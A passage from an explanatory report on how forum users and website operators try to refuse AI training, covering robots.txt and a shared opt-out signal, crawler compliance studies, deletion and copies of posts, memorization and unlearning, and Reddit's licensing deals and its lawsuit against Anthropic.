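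| ai.txt | The site's operator | AI training | Developers that choose to look for it | Usually nothing |
| Machine-readable license | The site's operator | Permitted uses and prices | Developers willing to accept terms | The site can refuse access or sue |
| Login wall or CAPTCHA | The site's operator | Access to pages | The site's own software | The scraper has to get past it |
| Do Not Train registry | Whoever lists a work | The listed works | Developers that check the registry | Usually nothing |
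| Bluesky's proposed signal | The account holder | Several kinds of reuse | Anyone who collects posts | Public criticism |
| Account setting or objection form | The user | The platform's own training | The platform | The user can complain to the platform or a regulator |

### What a website can put in robots.txt

The convention behind robots.txt dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. The operator of the nurse's multiple sclerosis forum might write:

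```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first group of lines is a request to GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to fetch nothing. The second is a request to all other crawlers to avoid members' profiles, but it leaves the threads open, so a company whose crawler has a different name can fetch marshlight's post without breaking any rule. The third is a new signal, which the largest AI companies have promised to read.

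The first two groups concern only fetching. Google's Gary Illyes said in a video that the standard covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards, as Southern (2026) reported on 22 October in *Google's Illyes*. The operator also cannot use the file to record that marshlight refuses and the pharmacist agrees. The file cannot allow a university to study fatigue but forbid it to re-host the posts, and it cannot recall copies that somebody made last year.

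Spawning, a company led in part by the artist Holly Herndon, created ai.txt, one of several other files meant to fill these gaps. A site can use it to set rules for AI training. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, dismisses such files as mere declarations. Spawning also runs a Do Not Train registry, which had more than 1.5 billion entries by late 2024, according to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*. Some developers have respected it, including the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A registry is more useful to an artist with a list of pictures than to a forum member who wrote one post and forgot about it.

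A machine-readable license goes further by letting software look up what a site permits and at what price. Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025 with Reddit among its supporters, lets a site's operator link from robots.txt to a file of these terms. But the operator sets the terms, so the nurse has no more control than before.

### The shared training signal

Until now, a website operator who wanted to refuse AI training had to know the name of every company's crawler and keep the list current. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would read a common opt-out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification and told an IETF mailing list that Anthropic was already building support for it.

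In the third group in the example, __usage_ai-training appears where a crawler's name would normally go, but it stands for a use, not a crawler. The group takes this form because existing programs can already read an ordinary group with an unfamiliar name, whereas Google's software discards robots.txt lines that it doesn't recognize, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

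Operators could easily misunderstand what the signal does. A forum with a wildcard rule telling every crawler to stay away has still stated no preference about training. A crawler that respects the signal may also keep fetching the pages, because the signal only covers how they are used afterward. Nobody honored it at the start of November. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company will honor it "in the coming months", that the effort is voluntary and that the company's existing crawler controls will stay in place.

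The same line will have different effects at different companies. Google will treat it as a refusal of both training and "grounding", which means supplying web pages to Gemini as it answers a question. Microsoft will let sites decide about grounding separately. If the forum's operator refuses training, someone who has just been diagnosed and asks Gemini where to find other patients may be less likely to hear about the forum. The operator can avoid this by adding a separate rule for Google, but only if they know that option exists.

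Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. She thinks it may still become the standard in practice if the four companies adopt it. She also regrets that it has no matching signal for search, since many sites would like to tell Google and Microsoft "search: yes; AI training: no".

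An IETF working group has spent nearly two years on a more general system. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's draft of 19 August, defines two uses that a site can allow or disallow, search and training. It defines training as changing the learned parameters of a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". Training a model that only calculates insurance risk would seem to fall outside this definition, as would copying posts into a public dataset, which doesn't train a model. If two statements about the same content conflict, the stricter one applies.

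The group hasn't reached consensus on these definitions, and its members are still arguing about a broader category for AI use after training. It also isn't building any way to enforce preferences, according to an IETF meeting summary. Under the draft, whoever receives a preference decides whether to follow it.

### Why the author's refusal gets lost

Ordinary forum members can't edit the forum's robots.txt and may never have heard of it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists lacked the technical knowledge to use them or couldn't change the file on the sites that hosted their work. Forum members are probably worse off than the artists, since they rarely have a site of their own. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt incomplete because "many creators do not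 control websites where their content may appear".

*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), the working group's companion draft, describes a more precise tool, a line that the server sends with each page. A site operator could use it to treat one thread differently from another, but the nurse's post is on the same page as 40 replies. If the operator marks that page for her sake, the refusal also covers the reply from the pharmacist, who might be glad for a chatbot to repeat the advice about medication.

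Copying makes refusal harder because a site's robots.txt doesn't cover copies held elsewhere. If someone quotes a user's post on another site, that site's robots.txt applies to the quotation. A person who downloads a torrent of Reddit's history never requests Reddit's robots.txt, and the Reddit archive on Hugging Face is subject to Hugging Face's own file.

Bluesky has tried to let users choose how their posts are reused. After the protest over Daniel van Strien's dataset in 2024, the company said it wanted users to be able to tell outside developers "whether they consent to this". In March 2025 it published a proposal that would let each account allow or disallow four kinds of reuse: generative AI, bulk datasets, public web archives, and bridges that carry posts to other networks. The choice would be part of the account's public data, where collectors could look it up by the account's identifier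 (DID). A user could therefore allow archiving but refuse AI training, a choice that a robots.txt file can't express for one person.

The proposal relies on good faith, much like robots.txt. It also applies to a whole account, so a user couldn't release their posts about films and withhold the ones about an illness. Pseudonymization can also prevent people from checking for refusals. Failla and Rossetti's Bluesky dataset replaces DIDs with numbers, so someone who downloads it can't look up whether an author has since refused. The publisher would have to check before replacing the identifiers, and keep a private list of them to check again later.

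### What users can switch off

The most familiar way to refuse is through a setting or form on the platform. The table compares five services, using the most recent dated terms or announcements for each.

| Platform | Default | What a user can refuse | Older posts | Outside scrapers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit may license posts for AI training | Nothing, for public posts | Included | The company's terms forbid scraping, but users have no setting | July 2026 |
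| X | Training on | Use of their posts to train Grok, X's chatbot | Included until the user switches training off | The setting doesn't apply to them | 2025 for the setting, October 2026 for the terms |
| Facebook and Instagram in the EU | Training on, for adults' public posts | Meta's training, through an objection form | Included, unless the user objected before training began | The objection doesn't apply to them | 2025 |
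| LinkedIn | Training on | Training of models that generate content | Included, back to 2003 | The setting doesn't apply to them | November 2025 |
| Bluesky | The company doesn't train generative models on posts | Outside reuse, under the proposal | Included in the account's choice | They would be asked to comply | March 2025 |

None of these choices lets a user stop an outside scraper. Someone who switches off training on X refuses only that company, and another developer may still get the same public posts from an archive. Bluesky comes closest to addressing outsiders, but it only asks them to respect users' choices. Its existing setting for hiding posts from people who aren't logged in is also only a request, and the app warns users that other apps may ignore it.

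In September 2025, LinkedIn told members in Europe, Canada and Hong Kong that it would start training on their data on 3 November, which gave them about six weeks to refuse beforehand. As with Meta's form, refusing later could prevent future training but couldn't undo training that had already happened.

In 2024 Meta's form also required objectors to explain how the processing affected them, even though they didn't know what the model would do. Meta has since dropped that requirement. After someone objects, Meta may still use information about them that appears in another person's public post or photograph.

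### Whether crawlers obey

The best test of crawler behavior is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), by Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University. They recorded visits to 36 university websites over 40 days and identified 130 bots by their self-declared names. On one busy site, they used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each: the site's normal file, one asking bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, one asking most bots to stay in one section of the site, and one asking most bots to fetch nothing. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines.

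The team measured compliance with the total ban as the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, so a bot that read the file and then left scored 100%. For the partial ban, requests for the permitted section also counted as compliance.

| Bot | Purpose | Had its operator promised to obey? | Partial ban | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | Yes | 100% | 100% |
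| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | No | 0% | 3% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | No | 90% | 20% |
| Headless Chrome | A browser that software controls without a screen | Unknown | 28% | 1% |

Average compliance across all types of bots fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the total ban. The 62% overstates the delay rule's effect, because many bots were already slow enough before it was introduced. In both ban tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt.

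The results come from one site, and two weeks is short for bots that check the file infrequently. Scrapers can also use false names, so impostors may account for some of Applebot's poor score. Still, when the ban was total, the two American training crawlers did what their operators had promised. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that reached a similar conclusion about the major AI crawlers.

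The unnamed browsers that scrapers often use ignored the total ban almost completely. This is the worst result in the table and the most relevant to re-hosted posts, because people who build a dataset with a script don't usually identify themselves under a well-known name. Robots.txt can therefore protect a forum fairly well from large companies that have a reputation to lose, but not from hobbyists.

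Compliance can also change when a company decides that a visit doesn't count as crawling. ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it, had a compliance score of 100% under the total ban in 2025. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that by August 2026 the bot was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI explained in its documentation that robots.txt might not apply because a user had started the request. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, finds that most bots of this kind ignore the file, while Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, reports that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored it. These visits mostly serve answers, not training, but the forum's members may not care about that difference if their posts appear in a chatbot's answers.

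A site that can't rely on requests can put up barriers. Operators have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, but Kim, Bock and colleagues note that AI now solves them easily and that they annoy human visitors. Blocking a scraper's internet address works until the scraper changes address. Services that filter traffic before it reaches the site offer stronger protection, though an operator can easily block too much. Fox warns that the "Block" option for AI training at Cloudflare, one such service, also stops the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for search.

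A login wall is probably the strongest of these barriers because every reader needs an account, which the forum can limit or close, though a scraper can still open one. It also hides the forum from search engines, and so from many of the people who need it.

### How refusals miss the finished dataset

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited the websites behind three large text corpora, including Dolma. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, between April 2023 and April 2024 the share of tokens covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% across those corpora, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. The audit also found sites whose terms of service and robots.txt contradicted each other.

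More recent figures count websites instead of text, so they don't directly extend that trend. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, which sells scraping services, reports that nearly 40% of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey the rules. *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, from specification.website, covers a much broader sample of 668,523 sites from the same month. Only 13% had rules for AI crawlers, and some of those rules give permission. Large sites presumably have staff who follow these matters, while a small patient forum run by two volunteers is more likely to be among the 87% without such rules.

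Even a clear refusal may come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of refusal in CommonPool, the image collection that Hong and colleagues had searched for personal data. It studied random-scale subsets of up to 128 million samples and, for the English captions, examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images.

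About 60% of the samples from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. Roughly a quarter came from servers that barred GPTBot from everything, but less than 1% came from servers that barred crawlers in general from everything. This gap matters because CommonPool distributes links, so each user has to download the images again. The download software doesn't use the name GPTBot by default, so it can collect images from a site that has banned AI training crawlers.

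Many of the sites also banned CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. CommonPool was built from Common Crawl's archive, and Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the operators added the ban after the crawl. If so, the dataset still linked to their images after they had withdrawn permission.

Many individual images also carried refusals, or at least warnings. The team estimates that about 122 million English samples in the full collection have a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata, and that 9 to 13% of all samples have a watermark. Different ways of searching for notices found largely different samples, so a developer who checked only one place would miss most of them. Notices and watermarks mainly show ownership, not whether the owner accepts AI training, and a forum post usually has neither. The team also had to judge many images by the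 terms of the company that stored them, because CommonPool omits the address of the page where each image appeared. Without that address, a developer can't find out what the page's owner wanted.

### Opt-out or opt-in

Supporters of opt-out have a strong argument about coverage. Most people don't answer messages from strangers, and their silence may have nothing to do with AI. A corpus of volunteers would be small and would overrepresent people who like the technology or have time to fill in forms. Public research could suffer most, because Longpre and colleagues argue that tighter restrictions may reduce the quality of open datasets, and a university studying fatigue can't buy access to restricted data as a large company can.

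Lee and colleagues favor opt-in because many people don't know that scraping and training are happening. Those people can't use an opt-out. An opt-out also wrongly puts the work on the person whose data is collected rather than on the developer, who only has to keep collecting. The nurse would have to find the setting on each platform, act before training starts, check again when the terms change, and write separately to archives whose names she doesn't know.

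Platforms rarely publish how many people use their settings, so the best evidence is indirect. In the Gallup survey of German Meta users, 7% were in favor, 66% were opposed, and about a quarter had no firm view. In practice, opt-in and opt-out differ mainly in how they treat people who do nothing. Meta might get data from little more than the 7% under opt-in, but under opt-out it also gets data from the undecided and from anyone opposed who never finds or finishes the form.

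The default can differ between sites. An opt-out is easier to defend on a programming forum than on one for people with multiple sclerosis. A developer who asked first on the multiple sclerosis forum would collect fewer posts, but the missing posts would come from the people with the most to lose from being included.

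## What happens when a post is deleted after it has been copied

Someone who missed the chance to opt out can still delete a post. In 2026 the nurse deletes her question about multiple sclerosis, and the forum takes the page down. Many people who hold copies never hear about the deletion. Those who do will remove the post only if they can find it in their files and are willing to act.

### On the platform

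The text of a deleted post may remain on the platform itself. On r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, a moderators' bot copies each new post into a comment, as Reagle explains in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (2023). When the author deletes the post, Reddit removes its text and username, but the bot's copy stays.

Reagle followed 5,390 recent posts in three advice forums for 100 days. Most deletions came within the first day or week, and after 40 days there were only a few a day. Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts in these forums. Ten had feared exposure, and nine no longer needed an answer. Of the 17 who discussed outside archives, 11 hadn't known about them. Most interviewees weren't very worried about surviving copies, as long as nobody could connect the copies to their other posts or their identity.

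Removing usernames from a dataset may give such people much of what they wanted from deletion. But only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted replied, and the rate was below 2% for those with "throwaway" accounts, which people create for a single sensitive post. The people most afraid of exposure may also be the least likely to answer a stranger.

On other platforms, posts keep disappearing for much longer. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) measured how many tweets could no longer be retrieved from Twitter. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025) did the same for TikTok posts about two German elections, and its figures now run to June 2026.

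| Posts | When the researchers checked | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | After 1 day | 6.1% |
| Tweets | After 10 days | 10.8% |
| Tweets | After 1 month | 15.6% |
| Tweets about online outrages | After about 10 years | Roughly half |
| TikToks, Saxony state election | Up to 4.5 months after the election | 18.7% |
| TikToks, German federal election | 16 months after the election | 39.7% |

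Posts can go missing without their authors deleting them. Users had hidden, but not deleted, about 44% of the missing tweets, and the rest include tweets that Twitter had removed. In the federal election collection, users had deleted or made private about two thirds of the missing TikToks. The share of posts that go missing also varies by subject. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) cites a comparison of 30 collections of tweets about particular events, in which 80% of the tweets were still available on average, but only 65% in some collections.

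Reagle suggests that researchers use only posts whose authors have had a chance to delete them. Waiting a month before collecting would be easy and would exclude most of the posts that end up deleted on Reddit's advice forums. It would work less well on Twitter, where about 2% of the original tweets disappeared every month for the first year and a half. It wouldn't have helped the nurse, who deleted her post after five years.

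### The first copy

A platform can help by sending out a deletion feed, a running list of posts that people have removed. Reddit requires companies that license its data to connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete something, according to a legal complaint quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*. Reddit's policy also bars licensees from using deleted posts, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Pixel Envy asks whether a company can disentangle a deleted post from a model it has already trained.

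Bluesky's firehose, an open feed, sends deletion notices even to people who have no agreement with the company, but the recipients still have to act on them. Marking a post as deleted, as *Paper Skygest* does, can keep it out of recommendations without erasing the text. An open feed also has a drawback because, as Reagle points out, if anyone could easily check which posts people had deleted, archivists could use that information to preserve them.

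Without a feed of deletions, the holder of a copy has to check each post with the platform. In 2022, Twitter's developer agreement required anyone who stored tweets to delete or change their copies to match the originals. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that the easiest way to comply was to analyze tweets as soon as they were collected, instead of keeping an archive. That isn't possible for a training corpus. If Reddit allowed one request per second, each covering 100 items, checking the 378 million posts and comments that Dolma started with just once would take about 44 days.

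The remaining option is to request removal through a form. Pushshift accepted these requests, but its backlog at one point exceeded a year, and some authors didn't know that archives like it existed.

### Later copies and derived datasets

Removing a post from one copy of a dataset rarely removes it from later copies made from it. For a short time, a service called Archivesort offered old Pushshift files that still contained posts Pushshift had since removed. Other people had repackaged Pushshift's data for BigQuery, Google's database service, and for ConvoKit, a collection of conversations for researchers.

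A publisher can release a new version of the dataset without the deleted posts and ask everyone to replace the old one. The developers of LAION-5B, a large collection of image links, did this in a much more serious case. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and a version without the detected links appeared in August 2024. But the developers couldn't retrieve the old version from people who had downloaded it.

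A new version can also draw attention to the posts it leaves out, because anyone with both versions can compare them and list the posts that people wanted to disappear. The publisher can make this a little harder by changing many other records at the same time, but then researchers can't easily tell why their results have changed.

Publishing post identifiers instead of text avoids much of this. Other researchers send the identifiers to the platform and get the text back, a step called hydration. If the nurse has deleted her post by then, the platform returns an error. Her deletion therefore applies to everyone who hydrates the dataset afterwards, even though she has never heard of it and nobody has processed a request. *PoliTok-DE* works this way, as do several large collections of tweets about COVID-19.

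Researchers who hydrated the dataset before she deleted the post still have her words, however, and anyone with a full archive can look up the identifier there. Training also requires the text itself, so a developer who uses an identifier-only corpus has to download the posts that are still available, and then holds copies of them. CommonPool links to its images but includes the full captions, so a name in a caption remains after the picture is deleted.

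Identifier-only datasets make research results less reliable. Two teams that retrieve the posts from the same list of identifiers a year apart get different posts, and the missing ones may be the most relevant. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that someone studying online abuse in old tweets could end up measuring how well Twitter removes it. Ruiz and colleagues wanted to study deleted TikToks, so they kept their own copies and had people examine a sample. About one in five of the sampled videos conveyed intolerance. The public interest is a good reason to keep a party's deleted campaign video, but it doesn't justify keeping someone's deleted question about night shifts and multiple sclerosis.

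Platforms can also restrict sharing of the identifiers. Twitter supported this sharing in 2022, but *The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov et al., 2026) reports that X's terms prohibit distributing its internal identifiers in bulk.

Datasets derived from posts are the hardest to correct. Olmo 3's developers used a model to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. If the nurse's thread were treated the same way, it might become a question about managing fatigue on a dialysis unit, with no identifier and none of her original sentences. Unless the developer had recorded which post produced which question, a deletion notice for the post would not help them find the question.

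### How a holder finds the right posts

The holder of a pseudonymized corpus may be unable to find the nurse's posts, even if willing to help. She can tell the holder that her username was marshlight, but the corpus identifies her only as user_48213.

If the holder kept the secret key or the replacement table, it can work out the user's code and delete everything under it. If it kept post identifiers instead, she has to supply the right one, which was probably in the link to her post, and she may no longer have that link. If it kept neither, it has to search the text. After five years she may not remember her exact words, and software may have masked or rewritten some of them. A search for the details that identify her would probably still find the post.

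The holder also has to check that she is marshlight. Otherwise, her ward manager could send the same request and learn from the reply whether she had posted. She could prove it by publishing an agreed phrase from her account, but not if she has closed the account. Either way, she has to tell a stranger that she is marshlight, which she may never have told anyone.

The Community Archive avoids some of these problems because people donate their own posts. It holds 5.4 million posts from 244 X accounts, and donors can withdraw theirs at any time through its website. The public dataset replaces account names with tokens and hashes the identifiers of accounts and posts. This helps protect people donors mention, but it also makes it harder for anyone with a downloaded copy to find a donor's posts. The archive's license lets people redistribute those copies freely.

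A scraper that collected posts indiscriminately is in a worse position because it may hold personal data it cannot inventory. The EDPB accepts this in its draft guidelines, according to the law-firm blog Privacy World. Before deleting the post or closing the account, someone in the nurse's situation would do best to save the post's link, text and date and contact the holders of any copies.

### What a trained model retains

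A model trained on the post may have memorized some of it. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

A model's output can match its training data without memorization, because some text is easy to guess, such as "sclerosis" after "multiple". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 similar passages written too late to be in it. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, while the rate expected without memorization, estimated from the comparison passages, was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the longer matches were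 probably memorized.

A more sensitive test calculates how likely the model is to produce a passage, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If the result is p, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of extracting it at least once. Cooper and colleagues applied this test to whole books, using a recent book by the same author as the comparison. They found almost no memorization of *Killer Instinct*, but found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Even so, someone making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Much of what a model retains may therefore never appear in its answers, and the nurse can't prove that her post is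 absent from a model by trying and failing to extract it.

Commercial models also reproduce training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 that extracted long, nearly exact passages of books from four of them, though most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

Bestsellers and encyclopedia articles exist in many copies, so how much of them models memorize is a poor guide to how much they memorize of forum posts. Models memorize more when they are larger and when the training data repeats a passage, according to earlier research summarized in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The effect of distinctive wording is harder to assess. Attackers have extracted rare and sensitive passages, so unusual wording doesn't protect a post, but this doesn't show that models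 memorize unusual text more readily. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but stresses that these are averages for particular models and datasets.

The nurse's post appeared in one thread, and deduplication would remove most exact copies, so a model probably couldn't reproduce it. The pharmacist's favorite advice, repeated in dozens of threads, is more likely to survive. Models also learn things about people without memorizing whole passages, which is presumably how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized who wrote new Reddit comments. If so, deleting a single post would not make a frequent poster much harder to recognize.

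### Retraining, unlearning and filters

A developer that wants to remove a post's influence from a model has three main options.

| Method | What the developer does | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model from scratch without the post | The post has no influence on the new model, if every copy and derived text is out of the data | The full cost of training |
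| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing model so that it stops producing the content | No firm guarantee | Much less computing, but often worse answers on other subjects |
| Output filter | Checks answers and blocks those that match the content | Nothing about what the model retains | A check on every answer |

Developers are unlikely to retrain a large model because one nurse deleted a post. But they regularly train new models, and the next one can be trained without it if the post has been removed from the corpus by then.

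Approximate unlearning usually means a short round of extra training meant to make the unwanted text less likely while leaving everything else intact. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that guaranteeing it remains an open problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", argues that many methods only suppress content. Rewording a question or asking it in another language often brings the content back. A little further training often does too, as does quantization, a routine step that stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. A developer could therefore undo the removal by accident.

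Ordinary conversation can have the same effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many unlearning methods failed when the model was given a correction or earlier dialogue. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the model's answers worse. The tests used multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models, so larger models may behave differently.

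Testing the model alone can also miss other copies of the post. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that such tests can't show whether data has been removed from the memory and document stores that many AI systems now use. A chatbot could still quote the nurse's post from a search index after the post's influence has been removed from the model.

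Filters are the quickest remedy and can help prevent word-for-word repetition. But according to Privacy World, the data stay in the model and the filter only prevents them "from showing". A filter that looks for the nurse's sentences may miss a paraphrase, and people who download the model and run it themselves can leave the filter out. For the filter to recognize her post, the developer has to keep its text, or at least a fingerprint of it, after she has asked for its deletion.

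## What platforms license and what they sue over

A company that licenses Reddit's data must delete a post when its author does, but a company that scrapes the post hasn't agreed to do so. Reddit charges for licenses and has sued over scraping, although it doesn't own most of the posts it licenses.

### Who owns a post

An author owns the copyright in a post from the moment of writing, as long as the wording shows a little creativity. The platform usually gets a non-exclusive license, so both it and the author may use the post and let others use it. If the nurse had asked her question about multiple sclerosis on Reddit, Reddit could sell a copy to Google, and she could still publish the question in a nursing magazine.

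Under US law, only someone who holds an exclusive right can sue for infringement. SerpApi, a scraping company Reddit has sued, relies on a 2018 appeals ruling that a non-exclusive licensee "may not sue others for infringement", according to PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*. As a non-exclusive licensee, Reddit therefore can't bring an ordinary infringement case over the nurse's words.

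The nurse could sue for copyright infringement herself, but she would first have to register her post with the US Copyright Office. Unless she had registered it early, she could claim only her actual losses and the copier's profits from the post, and both are probably close to nothing for one question about night shifts. Copyright also covers only her wording, so it doesn't stop anyone from repeating that a 34-year-old dialysis nurse has the disease.

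### The licensing deals

Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Reddit announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 without giving a price. Before its stock market listing that year, Reddit told investors it had signed data licenses worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

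Both buyers could have found much of the older text for free in an archive. A license gives them new posts in a structured form and permission to use them. It also comes with duties. Google must honor deletions and must not let others "extract and independently commercialize the licensed content", which stops Google from competing with Reddit as a seller.

Neither company's announcement mentioned paying users. An equal split of $60 million a year among Reddit's more than 100 million daily visitors would give each less than 60 cents. Most visitors write nothing, so people like the pharmacist, who answer questions for years, could reasonably expect more, but paying them more would require someone to decide what each answer was worth.

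Other sites have made similar deals. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Some members deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts. That year, Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, introduced a setting that lets users opt out of having their public posts shared with AI companies, an option Reddit doesn't offer.

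### What courts had said about public pages

Since platforms can't easily sue for infringement, they have tried other laws. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were about to quit. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and hiQ sued. In 2022 a federal appeals court concluded that the law probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. hiQ lost in the end, although people often cite the case as a victory for scrapers. That November a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two companies settled a few weeks later.

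Meta also relied on its terms when it sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled for Bright Data, because Meta's terms governed what people did as users of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta hadn't shown that Bright Data was logged in when it scraped. The ruling depended heavily on the wording of Meta's terms. Reddit's agreement covers anyone who uses the site, so scraping while logged out may still breach it, though a court would have to decide whether a bot's operator can accept a contract by loading a page.

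X sued Bright Data too and lost for a different reason. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup ruled that federal copyright law displaced X's claims over the copying of public posts. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive license. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to forbid copying, it would be running a private copyright system over other people's work. He also objected that X wanted an owner's power to exclude copiers while keeping the legal protection platforms have for material posted by others.

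Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* describes the resulting strategy for scrapers, which is to collect only public data and stay logged out. Reddit's two lawsuits are attempts to get around this strategy.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

On 4 June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a state court in San Francisco for allegedly scraping its forums to train the chatbot Claude. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited about 100,000 times. Its five claims all rest on California law, and none is for copyright infringement. The last column gives a federal judge's later reasons for treating each claim as more than a complaint about copying.

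| Claim | What Reddit has to prove, roughly | What goes beyond copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic accepted the User Agreement and broke it | Limits on commercial scraping, which copyright law doesn't impose |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic unfairly kept a benefit at Reddit's expense | Bypassing safeguards and misstating its own compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic's bots interfered with Reddit's servers | Unauthorized use of the servers and strain on them |
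| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users | The privacy rights that those contracts give users |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Much the same conduct as for unjust enrichment |

Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025. It argued that Reddit's state claims were essentially about unauthorized use of content, and that federal copyright law therefore preempted, or displaced, them.

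The Copyright Act preempts a state claim only if the material is the kind of work that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's, such as the right to copy or distribute the work. A claim can survive preemption if it has an "extra element" that changes its nature. For example, a museum might admit visitors on condition that they take no photographs. A visitor who photographs a painting has made a copy, but has also broken a promise about how to behave in the building.

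Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's posts, comments and votes probably meet the first part of the copyright preemption test. She sided with Reddit on the second part for all five claims and sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) highlights her reasoning on tortious interference. Thompson accepted that this claim concerned the privacy rights of Reddit's users, which have little to do with copying or distribution.

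The order decided only where the case would be heard. Anthropic had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and judges resolve any doubt against the party that moved it there. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order's broader statements, such as Thompson's remark that both companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", rest on Reddit's allegations. As of late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer those allegations on the merits.

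At the March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer challenged the contract theory central to Reddit's complaint, calling it "an allegation of a bargain", meaning that Reddit still has to prove an agreement existed. The lawyer accepted that the User Agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping. This helps Reddit establish what the agreement means, but not whether Anthropic ever accepted it.

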